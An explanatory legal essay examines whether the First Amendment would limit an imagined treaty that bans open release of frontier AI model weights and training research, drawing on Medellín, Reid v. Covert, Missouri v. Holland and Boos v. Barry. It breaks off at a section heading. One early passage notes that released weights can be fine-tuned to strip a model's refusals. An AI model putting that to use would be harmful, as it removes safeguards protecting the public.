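# First Amendment limits on treaties that restrict AI models and research publication

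## The legal rules and the technical terms the question turns on

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution bars Congress from making any law "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts apply that bar to the whole federal government. International agreements on artificial intelligence can conflict with it because governments may want to stop the spread of things that people publish, such as research papers and the files of a trained model.

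Suppose the United States has joined an agreement that requires each country to stop the open release of AI models trained with more than a threshold amount of computation. An American laboratory has a model above the threshold and wants to post its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, on a public website, along with a paper on how it did the training. Federal officials tell the laboratory to withhold the weights, and also the paper because it would help others build an equivalent model. The laboratory sues. The agreement is imaginary, although a similar draft has been published, and no court has decided such a case.

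### Papers, source code, weights and remote access

A research paper provides ideas, but someone who wants the model itself must still write the software, collect the data and pay for the computation, which would be expensive for a model above the threshold. Papers can still matter a great deal. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis that favours restricting dangerous models, recall that physicists who feared a German atomic bomb withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got their own measurement wrong, turned to heavy water, and never obtained enough of it for key experiments.

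Source code is a program in the form people write and read. For an AI model, it includes the program that trains the model and the program that runs it once trained. Engineers can study, change and use source code, though training code is of little use without data and a great many chips. Computers run object code, a machine-readable version that is almost meaningless to people, and judges have considered the difference between the two important.

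Weights let the recipient skip the training. With the weights and the model's architecture (the plan of how its parts connect), the recipient can run the model on their own machines, unmonitored. The recipient can also train the model a little further, which is one way to remove its refusals to help with dangerous requests. The laboratory cannot recall the copies. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, makes the related point that the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models exposes the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. A person who read the numbers in the weights file, however, would learn almost nothing from them.

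With remote access, usually through a programming interface called an API, the developer keeps the weights. A customer sends in text and gets an answer. The developer can filter requests, keep records and cut a customer off, so remote access is closer to selling a service than to publishing a file. The imagined agreement bars only open release, so the laboratory could keep offering remote access during its lawsuit.

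### The promise to other countries and the law at home

American lawyers use "treaty" more narrowly than international lawyers do. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2023) uses the term only for an agreement that two-thirds of the Senate has approved and the President has ratified. The Constitution sets out this process, but the United States rarely uses it.

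Scholars estimate that more than 90 per cent of the country's international agreements are executive agreements, which bind the United States under international law but which the President does not submit to the Senate for a two-thirds vote. Congress authorises some of them by ordinary legislation, as it did for the North American Free Trade Agreement. Others draw their authority from an earlier treaty, or from the President's own constitutional powers, as with the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War.

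Courts have never decided which subjects require a treaty. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention and other arms control treaties, it declared that it would consider agreements limiting American forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" only as treaties. A 1961 statute, since amended, generally forbids such commitments without a treaty or further legislation. It is unclear whether a ban on posting a commercial AI model limits "armaments" in this sense.

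A political commitment has no legal force at all, though breaking one can be costly in other ways. The Congressional Research Service gives the Helsinki Accords of 1975 as an example, a Cold War document that 35 countries signed. The AI diplomacy of 2026 looks closest to this kind, on what press accounts describe:

- In July, according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026), the United States, China and 19 other Asia-Pacific economies signed a joint statement backing open-source models built with "strong security assurance".
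- In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).
- In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, which Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, reported.

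The July statement leans towards open release, so the imagined agreement would change direction as well as make a stronger kind of promise. If the agreement were only a political commitment, officials could not cite it as law against the laboratory. They would need a domestic statute that already gave them the power to act against it.

A Senate-approved treaty may leave them in much the same position. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between countries, had found that the United States broke a treaty by failing to tell 51 Mexican nationals of their right to consular help. It ruled that American courts had to review each person's conviction and sentence. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum saying state courts would give effect to the ruling. José Medellín, one of the 51, was on death row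 in Texas for murder. He asked the Texas courts to follow the ruling and the memorandum. They refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas, 6–3.

The question was whether American judges could enforce an obligation that everyone agreed the United States had under international law. The majority held that a treaty becomes domestic law only if Congress passes a statute implementing it, or if the treaty itself conveys an intention to be "self-executing" and the United States ratifies it on those terms. A self-executing treaty automatically takes effect as federal law upon ratification. The majority read the treaty language closely to decide whether it was self-executing. Under the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, and the majority interpreted those words as a promise that governments would act later, through their political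 branches.

The AI agreement would probably fare no better, even if it said that "each party shall prohibit open release", because that clause would require each government to make a rule rather than being the rule itself. The majority noted that the Charter lacks the words "shall" or "must", which could suggest that stronger wording would be enough. But it also relied on an 1829 case, *Foster v. Neilson*, in which a treaty said that certain land grants "shall be ratified and confirmed" and the Court still treated it as a pledge to pass legislation.

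The President also cannot turn a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law alone. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this is the job of Congress, and Bush's memorandum failed largely for that reason. The holding was about overriding state law, which an order to a private laboratory might not do, but the reasoning seems to apply to such an order too. Under that reasoning, the President may still comply with a treaty by other lawful means, and for AI the obvious one is an existing statute, such as the export control laws.

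The federal appeals courts in *United States v. Postal* (1979) and *Hopson v. Kreps* (1980) took the view that a treaty cannot by itself impose criminal penalties, because that power belongs to Congress. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has not addressed the point directly. If the appeals courts are right, the laboratory's researchers could not go to prison for violating the agreement itself, only for violating its implementing legislation, the statute by which Congress turned the agreement into domestic law.

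Congress might never pass a law to carry out the treaty. Alexander Hamilton thought the House of Representatives had to carry out a valid treaty, but James Madison thought the House could deliberate and refuse. No court has settled this disagreement. If Congress refused, the United States could breach its promise to the other countries, while the agreement itself would not stop the laboratory from posting its files.

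### What a court would ask about the restriction

The laboratory would therefore challenge a statute, a regulation or an official's order. Because a treaty ranks below the Constitution, the First Amendment binds the United States government even when it acts to keep a promise to other countries. The amendment does not prevent foreign governments from enforcing their own bans on their own soil, or a private website from refusing to host the files.

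A judge would first decide coverage, meaning whether the First Amendment applies to the activity at all. Protection is the separate question of whether this particular restriction is invalid, and courts uphold many restrictions on covered speech. The paper should easily qualify as covered. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat research as speech, though perhaps with less protection for a company's research than for a university's. They think training algorithms are probably covered too, because engineers write them for one another to read, and that weights probably are not, because they work as instructions to a machine. They also present the opposing argument that a language model's function is to produce language, so that function is hard to separate from expression. They think text that a person generates through remote access to a model is likely to count as that person's speech, which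 gives customers as well as the developer a stake. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of this for AI. If the judge decided that weights are not covered, the speech claim over them would fail and only the claim over the paper would continue.

If the First Amendment covers the restricted material, the judge would next decide whether the rule is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based rule restricts speech because of its subject or message. In Mark and Scher's example, a ban on showing cannabis in public service announcements is content-based, while a ban on televising any such announcement after ten at night is content-neutral. An order against papers on how to train very large models looks content-based, since an official has to read a paper to know whether the order applies. A ban on posting the weights of any model above a computation threshold looks more neutral, because officials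 need to know only how much computation the laboratory used. But the Supreme Court also treats a rule as content-based when the government cannot justify it without referring to what the speech communicates, and the laboratory would argue that the government is justifying the ban by its fear of what the model might tell people. Mark and Scher also see a real chance that a court would find a rule content-based if it restricted models that fail a safety test, for example by explaining how to make a biological weapon.

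A prior restraint is a government order or licence requirement that stops speech before it occurs, rather than punishing it afterwards. If Congress made it a crime to post the weights, and the laboratory could be prosecuted only after posting them, the law would not be a prior restraint, even if it deterred the laboratory. A court order forbidding the paper would be the clearest example of a prior restraint, and the government would have to meet a much stricter test than the ordinary ones to defend it. A licensing scheme, under which the laboratory submits its model for testing and waits for approval as a drug company does, would also be a prior restraint if the First Amendment covers weights. Courts accept some licensing schemes, and Mark and Scher list the safeguards they look for: clear standards for approval, a prompt decision, review by a judge, and a burden on the government to justify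 a refusal. Citing *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), they add that a content-neutral scheme aimed only at the time, place and manner of speech does not need these safeguards. This slightly overstates the ruling, because the Court still required adequate standards and effective judicial review.

The answers so far determine which test a court applies. Most content-based rules face strict scrutiny, under which they must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Content-neutral rules face intermediate scrutiny, under which they must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden much more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher give a looser version of the intermediate test, taken from an equal-protection case, that omits the limit on how much speech a rule may burden. They are surely right that an important interest is easier to show than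 a compelling one. Their examples of interests that have qualified as important include highway safety and energy conservation.

Judges do not always take these questions in order. In software cases, they have sometimes upheld a rule because the government's reasons were sufficient, without deciding whether the First Amendment covered the software.

In the laboratory's case, much of the argument would be about how well the restriction fits its purpose. A computation threshold would cover an enormous model with no dangerous abilities and miss a small one that had them, and the laboratory's lawyers would bring evidence of both. The government could reply that the Supreme Court has explicitly said narrow tailoring does not mean perfect tailoring. The laboratory would also argue that keeping American weights off the internet achieves little if anyone can download comparable ones from a foreign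 developer. Here the agreement might help the government, since a ban that other countries also enforce is more likely to work than one the United States imposes alone.

It is less clear that the treaty promise itself would count as a compelling interest. In *Medellín*, the U.S. Supreme Court called the President's interests in mutual observance of a treaty and in good relations with foreign governments "plainly compelling", but the case was not about speech, and the Court ruled against the President's position.

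## Reid v. Covert and the reservations the United States attaches to treaties

The modern authority for ranking treaties below the Constitution comes from two murder cases on American military bases. Clarice Covert killed her husband, an Air Force sergeant, at an airbase in England, and Dorothy Smith killed hers, an Army officer, at a post in Japan. Both women were civilians, but the military tried them by court-martial, a trial before officers with no jury, under a statute that extended military law to people "accompanying the armed forces" abroad. Both received life sentences, despite considerable evidence that Smith was insane. A military appeals court later threw out Covert's conviction because of errors concerning her insanity defence, and the Air Force planned to try her again.

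By then both women were in custody in the United States, Smith in a federal prison in West Virginia. Their cases reached the U.S. Supreme Court as petitions for habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention. The petitioners argued that the Constitution entitled a civilian to a civilian trial, with a grand jury and a trial jury.

The government replied, in part, that Congress could authorise the courts-martial as a means of carrying out agreements with Britain and Japan. Under a 1942 executive agreement, Britain let American military courts exercise exclusive jurisdiction over offences by servicemen and their dependents in Britain, and the United States promised that those courts would be able and willing to punish offences against British law. The United States had a similar arrangement with Japan.

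In June 1956 the Court ruled for the military. The majority held that a citizen tried abroad by the American government for a crime committed there had no right to a jury. It relied heavily on *In re Ross* (1891), which had upheld an American consul's conviction of a sailor in Japan. The Court then agreed to hear the cases again, and in June 1957, in *Reid v. Covert*, it reversed itself six to two. Justice Harlan was the only member of the 1956 majority to change sides. Two others had retired. Justice Brennan, who replaced one of them, voted for the women, and Justice Whittaker, who replaced the other, took no part.

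### Black's argument about treaties

Justice Black wrote the leading opinion, which three other Justices joined. He called it "obvious and decisive" that an agreement with another country cannot give Congress, or any other part of the government, power free from constitutional limits. He also gave good reasons for this conclusion.

In Reid v. Covert, Justice Black argued that the wording of the Supremacy Clause does not exempt treaties from the Constitution. Under the clause, federal statutes are supreme law if Congress makes them "in Pursuance" of the Constitution, whereas treaties need only be made "under the Authority of the United States". Black explained that the drafters chose this wording to keep in force treaties made before the Constitution existed, including the peace treaties that ended the Revolutionary War.

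Black also argued that if a treaty could override the Bill of Rights, the President and the Senate could in effect amend the Constitution without the consent of three-quarters of the states, which an amendment requires. He accepted that the country might one day be unable to meet its foreign commitments within constitutional limits, and said the remedy then was an amendment. He thought this was more practical than it sounds, since the states had taken on average under two years to ratify each of the 22 existing amendments.

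Black's last argument relied on the equal rank of treaties and statutes, under which a later statute overrides an earlier treaty. He said it would be very odd if a treaty did not have to comply with the Constitution when a statute, which does, could override it. He added in a footnote that an executive agreement could hardly rank higher than a treaty, which extends his argument to the form that most American agreements take.

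### How much of the opinion is binding

The lead opinion had only four of eight votes, short of a majority. The two Justices who supplied the fifth and sixth votes for the result wrote separately and more cautiously. Justice Frankfurter emphasised that he was deciding only whether the military could try civilian dependents in peacetime for crimes punishable by death. He treated the effect on relations with Britain and Japan as a practical matter and found the government's fears unconvincing. In seven years, the Army had thought a general court-martial for murder advisable for only 13 civilians overseas.

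Justice Harlan thought some constitutional guarantees might not apply abroad where they would be "impracticable and anomalous". He thought requiring a jury trial for every minor black-market offense on a base in Japan would be an example. He voted for the women because theirs were capital cases. Neither he nor Frankfurter endorsed Black's passage on treaties.

Under *Marks v. United States* (1977), when no opinion has a majority, the holding is the position of the Justices who concurred in the judgment on the narrowest grounds. On that approach, *Reid*'s holding is limited to capital trials of civilian dependents in peacetime, and Black's general statement about international agreements is only persuasive authority.

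This reading probably understates what the case decided. The government relied on executive agreements and lost, so the case means at least that such an agreement could not take away these two women's right to a jury. Harlan was also closer to Black than his narrow vote suggests. He said that appealing to the country's inherent sovereign powers in dealing with foreign nations begged the question, and he could find no source for the statute except Congress's power to regulate the armed forces. The two dissenters, Justices Clark and Burton, said the cases did not concern the relationship between treaties and the Constitution at all, so they did not defend the opposite view of treaties either.

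Earlier judicial statements supported the same view but had the same weakness. Black quoted *Geofroy v. Riggs* (1890), where the Court said the treaty power does not extend "so far as to authorize what the Constitution forbids". But the Court in that case upheld a treaty right allowing French citizens to inherit land in Washington, so it did not need to decide what happens when a treaty exceeds that limit.

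Later decisions have removed most of the doubt. In *Kinsella v. Singleton* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the ban on peacetime courts-martial to dependents accused of noncapital crimes. Clark, who had dissented in *Reid*, wrote the majority opinion. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), a free-speech case, a majority quoted Black's sentence as established law. Harlan's and Frankfurter's cautious concurrences have influenced how the Court decides which rights apply outside the country. The Court drew on their practical approach in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), when it held that detainees at Guantánamo Bay could seek habeas corpus.

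The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes summaries of American law called Restatements, which courts often follow although they are not law themselves. Its fourth Restatement on this subject, *The Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, adopts the rule that courts will not give a treaty provision domestic effect if doing so would violate an individual's constitutional rights. It makes no exception for particular rights and does not limit the rule to capital cases. Its treaty chapters do not cover executive agreements, so a lawyer would still cite *Reid* directly for those.

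Some scholars have questioned the rule, including Spiro in *Treaties, international law, and constitutional rights*, though he acknowledges that hardly any proposition in the field has wider support. A government lawyer defending an AI restriction could cite this scholarship, but it would be a weak main argument against a rule that a majority of the Court has endorsed in a speech case.

Frankfurter and Harlan's doubts about which rights follow an American to a base in Japan hardly matter for the laboratory in the imagined case, because it posts its files from California, where the First Amendment clearly applies. Location could matter for its foreign subsidiaries. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, even when closely affiliated with American ones.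 Officials might therefore find it easier to restrict a separately incorporated research office in London than the parent company, if they had legal authority to reach it.

*Reid* would not by itself win the laboratory's case. The women had a right to a jury and the court-martial had none, so the Court only had to decide whether the right applied. Free-speech cases are rarely that simple. A court would still weigh the government's reasons under strict or intermediate scrutiny, and it could consider evidence about the agreement at that stage. *Reid* prevents the government from using a treaty to avoid that scrutiny. According to Justia's *Constitutional Limitations on the Treaty Power*, establishing that the Constitution limits treaties is only the beginning, because lawyers have no agreed standard for what the limits are.

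### Missouri v. Holland and the powers of the states

The best-known case on the other side is Missouri v. Holland (1920). In 1913 Congress passed a law to protect migratory birds, and two federal trial courts struck it down on the ground that the Constitution left wild game to the states. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect the birds, and Congress passed a new statute in 1918 to carry it out. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden, Ray Holland, from enforcing the statute, and lost in the Supreme Court.

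The treaty apparently gave Congress a power it had lacked before. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Court, accepted that the earlier statute might have been invalid but said this did not settle whether the later one was valid. He also left open whether "the authority of the United States" meant more than the formal steps for making a treaty. Opponents of the decision took this as a hint that a treaty could do anything. Frank Holman, a president of the American Bar Association, campaigned on that fear, and Senator John Bricker of Ohio proposed a constitutional amendment to limit treaties and executive agreements. One version fell one vote short of the required two-thirds in the Senate in 1954.

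Black answered the fear three years later by separating two kinds of constitutional limit. Missouri had relied on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution does not give the national government. Because the Constitution does give it the power to make treaties, a valid treaty in Black's view takes nothing that the amendment reserved. The First Amendment is a prohibition that limits even the powers the government has. Holmes had noted that the bird treaty did not violate any "prohibitory words" in the Constitution.

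This distinction is sound, so *Missouri v. Holland* would be of little help to a government defending an AI agreement. Congress can regulate the training and distribution of AI models as interstate and international business without any treaty. The government's difficulty would be the prohibition on abridging speech, which Holmes did not suggest a treaty could remove.

The reach of *Missouri v. Holland* is uncertain. The encyclopedia entry *Missouri v. Holland (1920)* notes that the Constitution's text does not limit the treaty power to particular subjects and leaves its relationship to the Tenth Amendment unclear. The Court had a chance to revisit *Holland* in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Federal prosecutors had charged Carol Anne Bond under the statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention for spreading irritant chemicals where a woman involved with her husband would touch them.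 The majority avoided the constitutional question by holding that the statute did not reach such a local crime. Justice Scalia, in a separate opinion, would have rejected the view that a treaty can enlarge the legislative powers of Congress.

### Void at home, binding abroad

If an American judge rules that officials cannot stop a laboratory from publishing its files, and the laboratory posts them, the United States is still obligated to the other treaty parties to impose the ban it promised.

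The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contains the main international rules on treaties. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and accepts much of it as customary law, meaning rules that bind countries through consistent practice. Under article 27, a country may not invoke its internal law "as justification for its failure to perform a treaty". Internal law includes a country's constitution and the rulings of its highest court.

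Article 46 contains a narrow exception. A country can escape a treaty if its consent manifestly violated an internal rule of fundamental importance about "competence to conclude treaties". A violation is manifest only if it would be objectively evident to any country acting normally and in good faith. The United States would struggle to show that the rule concerned competence and that the violation was manifest. The First Amendment limits what the government may do to speakers and is not obviously a rule about who may conclude a treaty, although an American lawyer could argue that nobody has competence to promise something the Constitution forbids. The violation would also hardly be manifest, because American courts have never decided whether model weights are protected speech.

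International judges have read the exception strictly. In *Cameroon v. Nigeria* (2002), Nigeria argued that a boundary declaration signed by its head of state was invalid because the country's governing military council had never approved it. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument, saying that countries have no general duty to follow constitutional developments in other countries. By that reasoning, China or France would not need to keep track of American free-speech law before relying on an American promise.

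The likely result is a breach that the President cannot cure. The other parties could demand compensation or a substitute for the promised ban, and they could suspend their own obligations if the breach was serious enough. *Medellín v. Texas*, discussed above, led to a comparable breach for a different reason. Texas executed José Medellín in August 2008, and the International Court of Justice found in January 2009 that the execution had violated the court's order to prevent it.

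*Reid* caused less trouble abroad than might be expected. By 1957 a newer NATO agreement had given host countries the first right to try dependents for most serious crimes, so Britain could prosecute the next such case itself. Congress did not pass a general statute letting civilian federal courts try people who accompany the forces overseas until 2000. An AI agreement would lack this kind of fallback, because if an American court allowed a model's weights to be published online, no foreign government could retrieve the copies.

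### How the Senate avoids the conflict

Before joining a treaty, the United States usually deals with this problem by attaching a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of a provision for the country making it. Because the obligation never arises, an American court cannot cause a breach of it.

The clearest example concerns the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a broad human rights treaty that the United States ratified in 1992. Article 20 requires countries to prohibit propaganda for war, and also advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that constitutes incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Congress could not pass the law that article 20 requires, because the First Amendment protects much of this speech. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker means to produce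 imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

The American reservation to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights provides that article 20 "does not authorize or require legislation or other action by the United States" that would restrict free speech and association protected by the US Constitution and laws. The word "authorize" rules out the argument, based on *Missouri v. Holland*, that the treaty gives Congress a new power. The Senate also declared the Covenant's main articles non-self-executing, so that judges could not apply them directly.

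Two years later the United States joined the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination. Article 4 requires countries to make it a crime to spread ideas based on racial superiority or hatred, and to ban organisations that promote racial discrimination. The US reservation notes that American law protects speech extensively, and states that the United States "does not accept any obligation under this Convention" to restrict speech rights to the extent that its Constitution and laws protect them. It specifically mentions article 4 and article 7, which covers education and culture.

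Other governments have criticised American reservations, though free speech has not been their main complaint. Eleven European countries objected to reservations to the Covenant, mainly the one that preserved the death penalty for crimes committed by minors and the one that limited the ban on cruel treatment. Several of them had their own reservations to the ban on war propaganda. Under the race convention, a reservation counts as incompatible if at least two-thirds of the parties object, and far fewer objected to the American one. The committee that monitors that convention has nonetheless repeatedly urged the United States to withdraw or narrow its reservation.

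The most relevant objections were to an earlier reservation, attached to the Genocide Convention. When it ratified in 1988, the United States stated that nothing in the convention required or authorised action prohibited by the Constitution "as interpreted by the United States". Denmark, Norway, Sweden and others replied that a country may not use its internal law to excuse a failure to perform a treaty. The Netherlands complained that the wording left it unclear how much the United States had agreed to do. The complaint seems fair, because a foreign government could not tell which duties remained without predicting how American judges would rule.

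In its General Comment 24 of 1994, the Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the Covenant, said that countries could not make reservations that conflicted with the Covenant's object and purpose, and that the Committee itself should judge which ones did. It said, for example, that a country may not reserve the right to permit the advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred, which is very close to the American position on article 20. The Committee added that an invalid reservation will generally be "severable", meaning that the country remains a party to the Covenant without the benefit of the reservation.

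The United States rejected this in 1995, and Britain and France also objected. The United States argued that its reservations were an essential part of its consent, so nobody could remove them and hold it to the rest of the treaty. It also denied that the Committee's interpretations were binding. In 2011 the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that develops international law, proposed a compromise. A country with an invalid reservation would be presumed to stay bound by the treaty without that reservation, unless it had expressed a contrary intention, as the United States plainly has.

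Even if the Committee is right and article 20 binds the United States in full, *Reid* would prevent a prosecutor from using it to punish protected speech. A successful challenge to the reservation would only put the United States in breach of the treaty, which the reservation was meant to prevent.

### The price of a reservation in an AI agreement

The American reservation to article 20 affects only one of the Covenant's many provisions. The United States still has obligations to other countries under the rest, including to guarantee fair trials and freedom from torture. The central duty in the imagined AI agreement is to stop the open release of powerful models and of research that would help others build them. A reservation covering all protected speech could release the United States, which has many of the leading laboratories, from much of that duty.

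The Vienna Convention might not permit a First Amendment reservation to an AI treaty. Article 19 bars reservations that are incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose, and a treaty can also prohibit reservations itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its main articles, but its inspection rules allow for constitutional limits on searches. An AI agreement could do the same. Under article 20 of the Vienna Convention, a reservation requires every party's acceptance if the treaty has few negotiating countries and all of them regarded its full application as essential. An agreement among the handful of countries able to train the largest models would probably meet that description. In a treaty between only the United States and China, a reservation would amount to a request to renegotiate.

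Reciprocity would also be a problem. A reservation normally relaxes the same obligation for the other parties in their dealings with the reserving country. This matters little under a human rights treaty, since Germany has no reason to allow racist propaganda just because the United States does. It would matter a great deal under an AI treaty. If American laboratories could publish a training method, China could claim the same freedom towards the United States, and a method published by researchers in either country would be available to everyone.

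How far a reservation would reduce American obligations depends on which of the treaty's restrictions violate the First Amendment, a question American courts have not yet decided. The usual wording excludes only duties to restrict *protected* speech. If courts held that model weights fall outside the First Amendment, or that a ban on posting them passes the relevant test, the United States would still have to impose that ban, and the reservation would mainly exempt research papers. If courts struck down the restrictions on both weights and papers, the United States would have few obligations left under the agreement. The existing reservations also refer to speech protected by American "laws" as well as the Constitution, so Congress might reduce the obligation by passing a statute. A careful partner would ask the United States to delete "laws", but would still have to sign, and perhaps begin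 restricting its own laboratories, before knowing how many of the American commitments the courts would allow.

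## Boos v. Barry and Bullfrog Films: courts strike down speech limits defended by treaty

Under *Reid v. Covert*, a treaty cannot take away a constitutional right, but the case does not settle whether a treaty can help the government justify a speech restriction. The two decisions that come closest to that question both date from the spring of 1988. In each, the government cited an international agreement to defend a limit on speech, and lost. The Supreme Court left open whether such a defence could ever work.

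### Signs outside the embassies

In 1938 Congress banned the display, within 500 feet of a foreign embassy in Washington, of any sign tending to bring that embassy's government into "public odium" or "public disrepute". The ban covered only signs, so a protester could legally shout the same words. A separate clause made it illegal for three or more people to gather near an embassy and then refuse a police order to disperse.

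Michael Boos and Bridget Brooker wanted to stand outside the Soviet embassy with signs reading "Solidarity" and "Release Sakharov", a reference to the dissident physicist. J. Michael Waller wanted to carry a sign reading "Stop the killing" outside the Nicaraguan embassy. All three sued to have the law struck down.

The government could rely on Article 22 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961), which gives host countries a "special duty to take all appropriate steps" to protect an embassy against intrusion or damage, and to prevent any disturbance of its peace or "impairment of its dignity". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents* (1987) argued that protecting the security, dignity and peaceful enjoyment of foreign missions was a compelling interest, and that the law was narrowly tailored to it.

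The D.C. Circuit had already accepted this in *Finzer v. Barry*, in an opinion by Judge Robert Bork. Chief Judge Patricia Wald dissented, complaining that the majority had not carefully asked whether international obligations and security concerns "are really implicated at all".

In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down the ban on signs by five votes to three, with Justice Kennedy taking no part. The District of Columbia and the Justice Department had tried to avoid strict scrutiny by arguing that the ban was content-neutral, because each foreign government's policies, not American officials, determined which messages the law kept away from its embassy. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed in her opinion that this made the law neutral between viewpoints. But she concluded that it was still content-based, because it banned a whole category of speech, criticism of foreign governments,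 while allowing praise.

The District also argued that the law targeted a "secondary effect" of the signs, a breach of the country's duty to shield diplomats from insult. Two years earlier, the Court had used the idea of secondary effects to uphold zoning rules for adult cinemas, because the city was worried about nearby crime and property values, not the films. O'Connor replied that the duty to diplomats was entirely about how they would react to what the signs said, and that a listener's reaction is a direct effect of speech. Only two Justices joined this part of her opinion, but Justices Brennan and Marshall, who disliked the whole idea of secondary effects, agreed that the ban was content-based, so five Justices held that view.

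In the imagined AI case, the government might similarly argue that an order against a paper on training methods is about keeping a promise to China, not the paper's content. That argument would probably fail, because the promise itself would restrict papers based on what they teach. It is less clear that the argument would fail for a ban on posting weights, because the feared harm comes mostly from people running the file.

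### Whether the treaty made the interest compelling

Because the ban was content-based, the government needed a compelling interest. O'Connor first conceded that, "as a general proposition", the United States has "a vital national interest in complying with international law". The country protects foreign diplomats partly so that other countries will protect American ones, she wrote, and she called the national interest in protecting diplomats "powerful indeed".

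She then quoted Justice Black's sentence from *Reid* and concluded from it that international law's recognition of an interest "does not automatically render that interest 'compelling'" for First Amendment purposes.

The word "automatically" means that an interest recognised in a treaty may still be compelling, but the government has to establish this on some ground other than the treaty's recognition of it. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that international law recognises an interest in the dignity of diplomats and that this interest is compelling, and it struck down the ban for a different reason. The sentence containing "automatically" was therefore not strictly necessary to the result, and a later court could decline to treat it as binding. That would be a bold step, since five Justices joined this part of the opinion and the sentence follows closely from *Reid*.

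The Court also declined to decide whether "the dictates of international law could ever require" an adjustment of First Amendment analysis "to accommodate the interests of foreign officials". A government lawyer would cite this as proof that the question is still open. But the question the Court reserved concerns the interests of foreign officials, such as an ambassador who does not want to see an insulting sign from the window, while an AI agreement would be meant to protect the general public in every country that joined. The Court has therefore neither accepted nor rejected the argument that a treaty meant to protect the public should change the analysis.

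The government could argue, more ambitiously, that complying with treaties is itself the compelling interest, whatever a treaty's subject. O'Connor's phrase "vital national interest" gives this argument some support, as does a similar remark about treaty observance in *Medellín v. Texas*.

This argument creates a problem at the next stage of strict scrutiny, narrow tailoring. If the government's interest is complying with the treaty, any restriction the treaty requires is narrowly tailored, because nothing less would comply. The President and a foreign government could then make almost any speech restriction pass strict scrutiny by writing it into an agreement, which would return to them most of the power that *Reid* denied treaty-makers.

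A court that noticed the problem would probably focus on the danger that led the countries to make the promise, rather than on the promise itself. The agreement could still be evidence of that danger. If several governments with conflicting interests all accepted burdensome limits on their own laboratories, a judge might reasonably infer that the danger was serious.

### The narrower statute

The ban on signs failed because Congress had already found a less restrictive way to carry out the same treaty. Section 112 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to wilfully "intimidate, coerce, threaten, or harass" a foreign official or to obstruct one at work. The 1972 version also punished picketing for those purposes, but Congress repealed that part in 1976 because it was concerned that it restricted protected speech.

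Section 112 applied everywhere except the District of Columbia, apparently because Congress had heard that the District already had a similar law. The protesters argued that if section 112 was enough for the rest of the country, it should be enough for Washington. The District replied that Washington had more embassies than other places. O'Connor doubted this, noting reports that New York had more foreign missions, and said the number was irrelevant because the need to protect dignity doesn't depend on it.

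Congress also weakened the District's case in 1986, while the lawsuit was under way. It stated in a resolution that the District's law might be inconsistent with free speech, and it asked the local council to review the law. The council voted to repeal it if Congress first extended section 112 to Washington. The Court treated Congress as the body mainly responsible for carrying out the Vienna Convention, and concluded that Congress no longer thought the ban on signs was necessary to do so. This deference to the political branches on a treaty question was unusual because it helped the protesters.

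The wording of article 22 made the reasoning easier. A duty to take "all appropriate steps" leaves each country to decide what is appropriate, so the United States could drop the ban on signs without obviously breaking its promise. The negotiators of an AI agreement would face an awkward choice between flexible and specific wording. If the agreement let each country control dangerous models by whatever means it thought suitable, an American laboratory would argue that the government had to use the mildest of them, perhaps a period of testing before release. If the agreement required a ban on posting weights, no milder law would keep the promise. The laboratory could still argue that a milder law would deal with the danger, and the court would have to decide whether the alternative must also satisfy the treaty. *Boos* did not settle that question, because the milder statute in that case did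 both.

All eight Justices upheld the clause on gatherings. Read literally, it let the police break up any group near an embassy for any reason, and the Court agreed that this was a problem. But the appeals court had already narrowed the clause so that the police could disperse only a gathering directed at an embassy, and only when they reasonably believed that it threatened the embassy's "security or peace". The protesters argued that "peace" was too vague, but the Court answered that in this setting it plainly meant that nobody had disrupted, or was about to disrupt, the embassy's normal work.

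Article 22 protects both the peace and the dignity of an embassy, so the government could cite it in support of both clauses. The Court struck down the clause aimed at the message but upheld a narrowed reading of the clause aimed at disorder. Judges might narrow an AI statute in a similar way, because the Court said that federal judges must read a federal statute narrowly if this is fairly possible and would avoid a constitutional problem. For example, a judge might read a broad ban on "hazardous AI research" as covering only detailed instructions for building a model above the agreed threshold.

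### The documentary films

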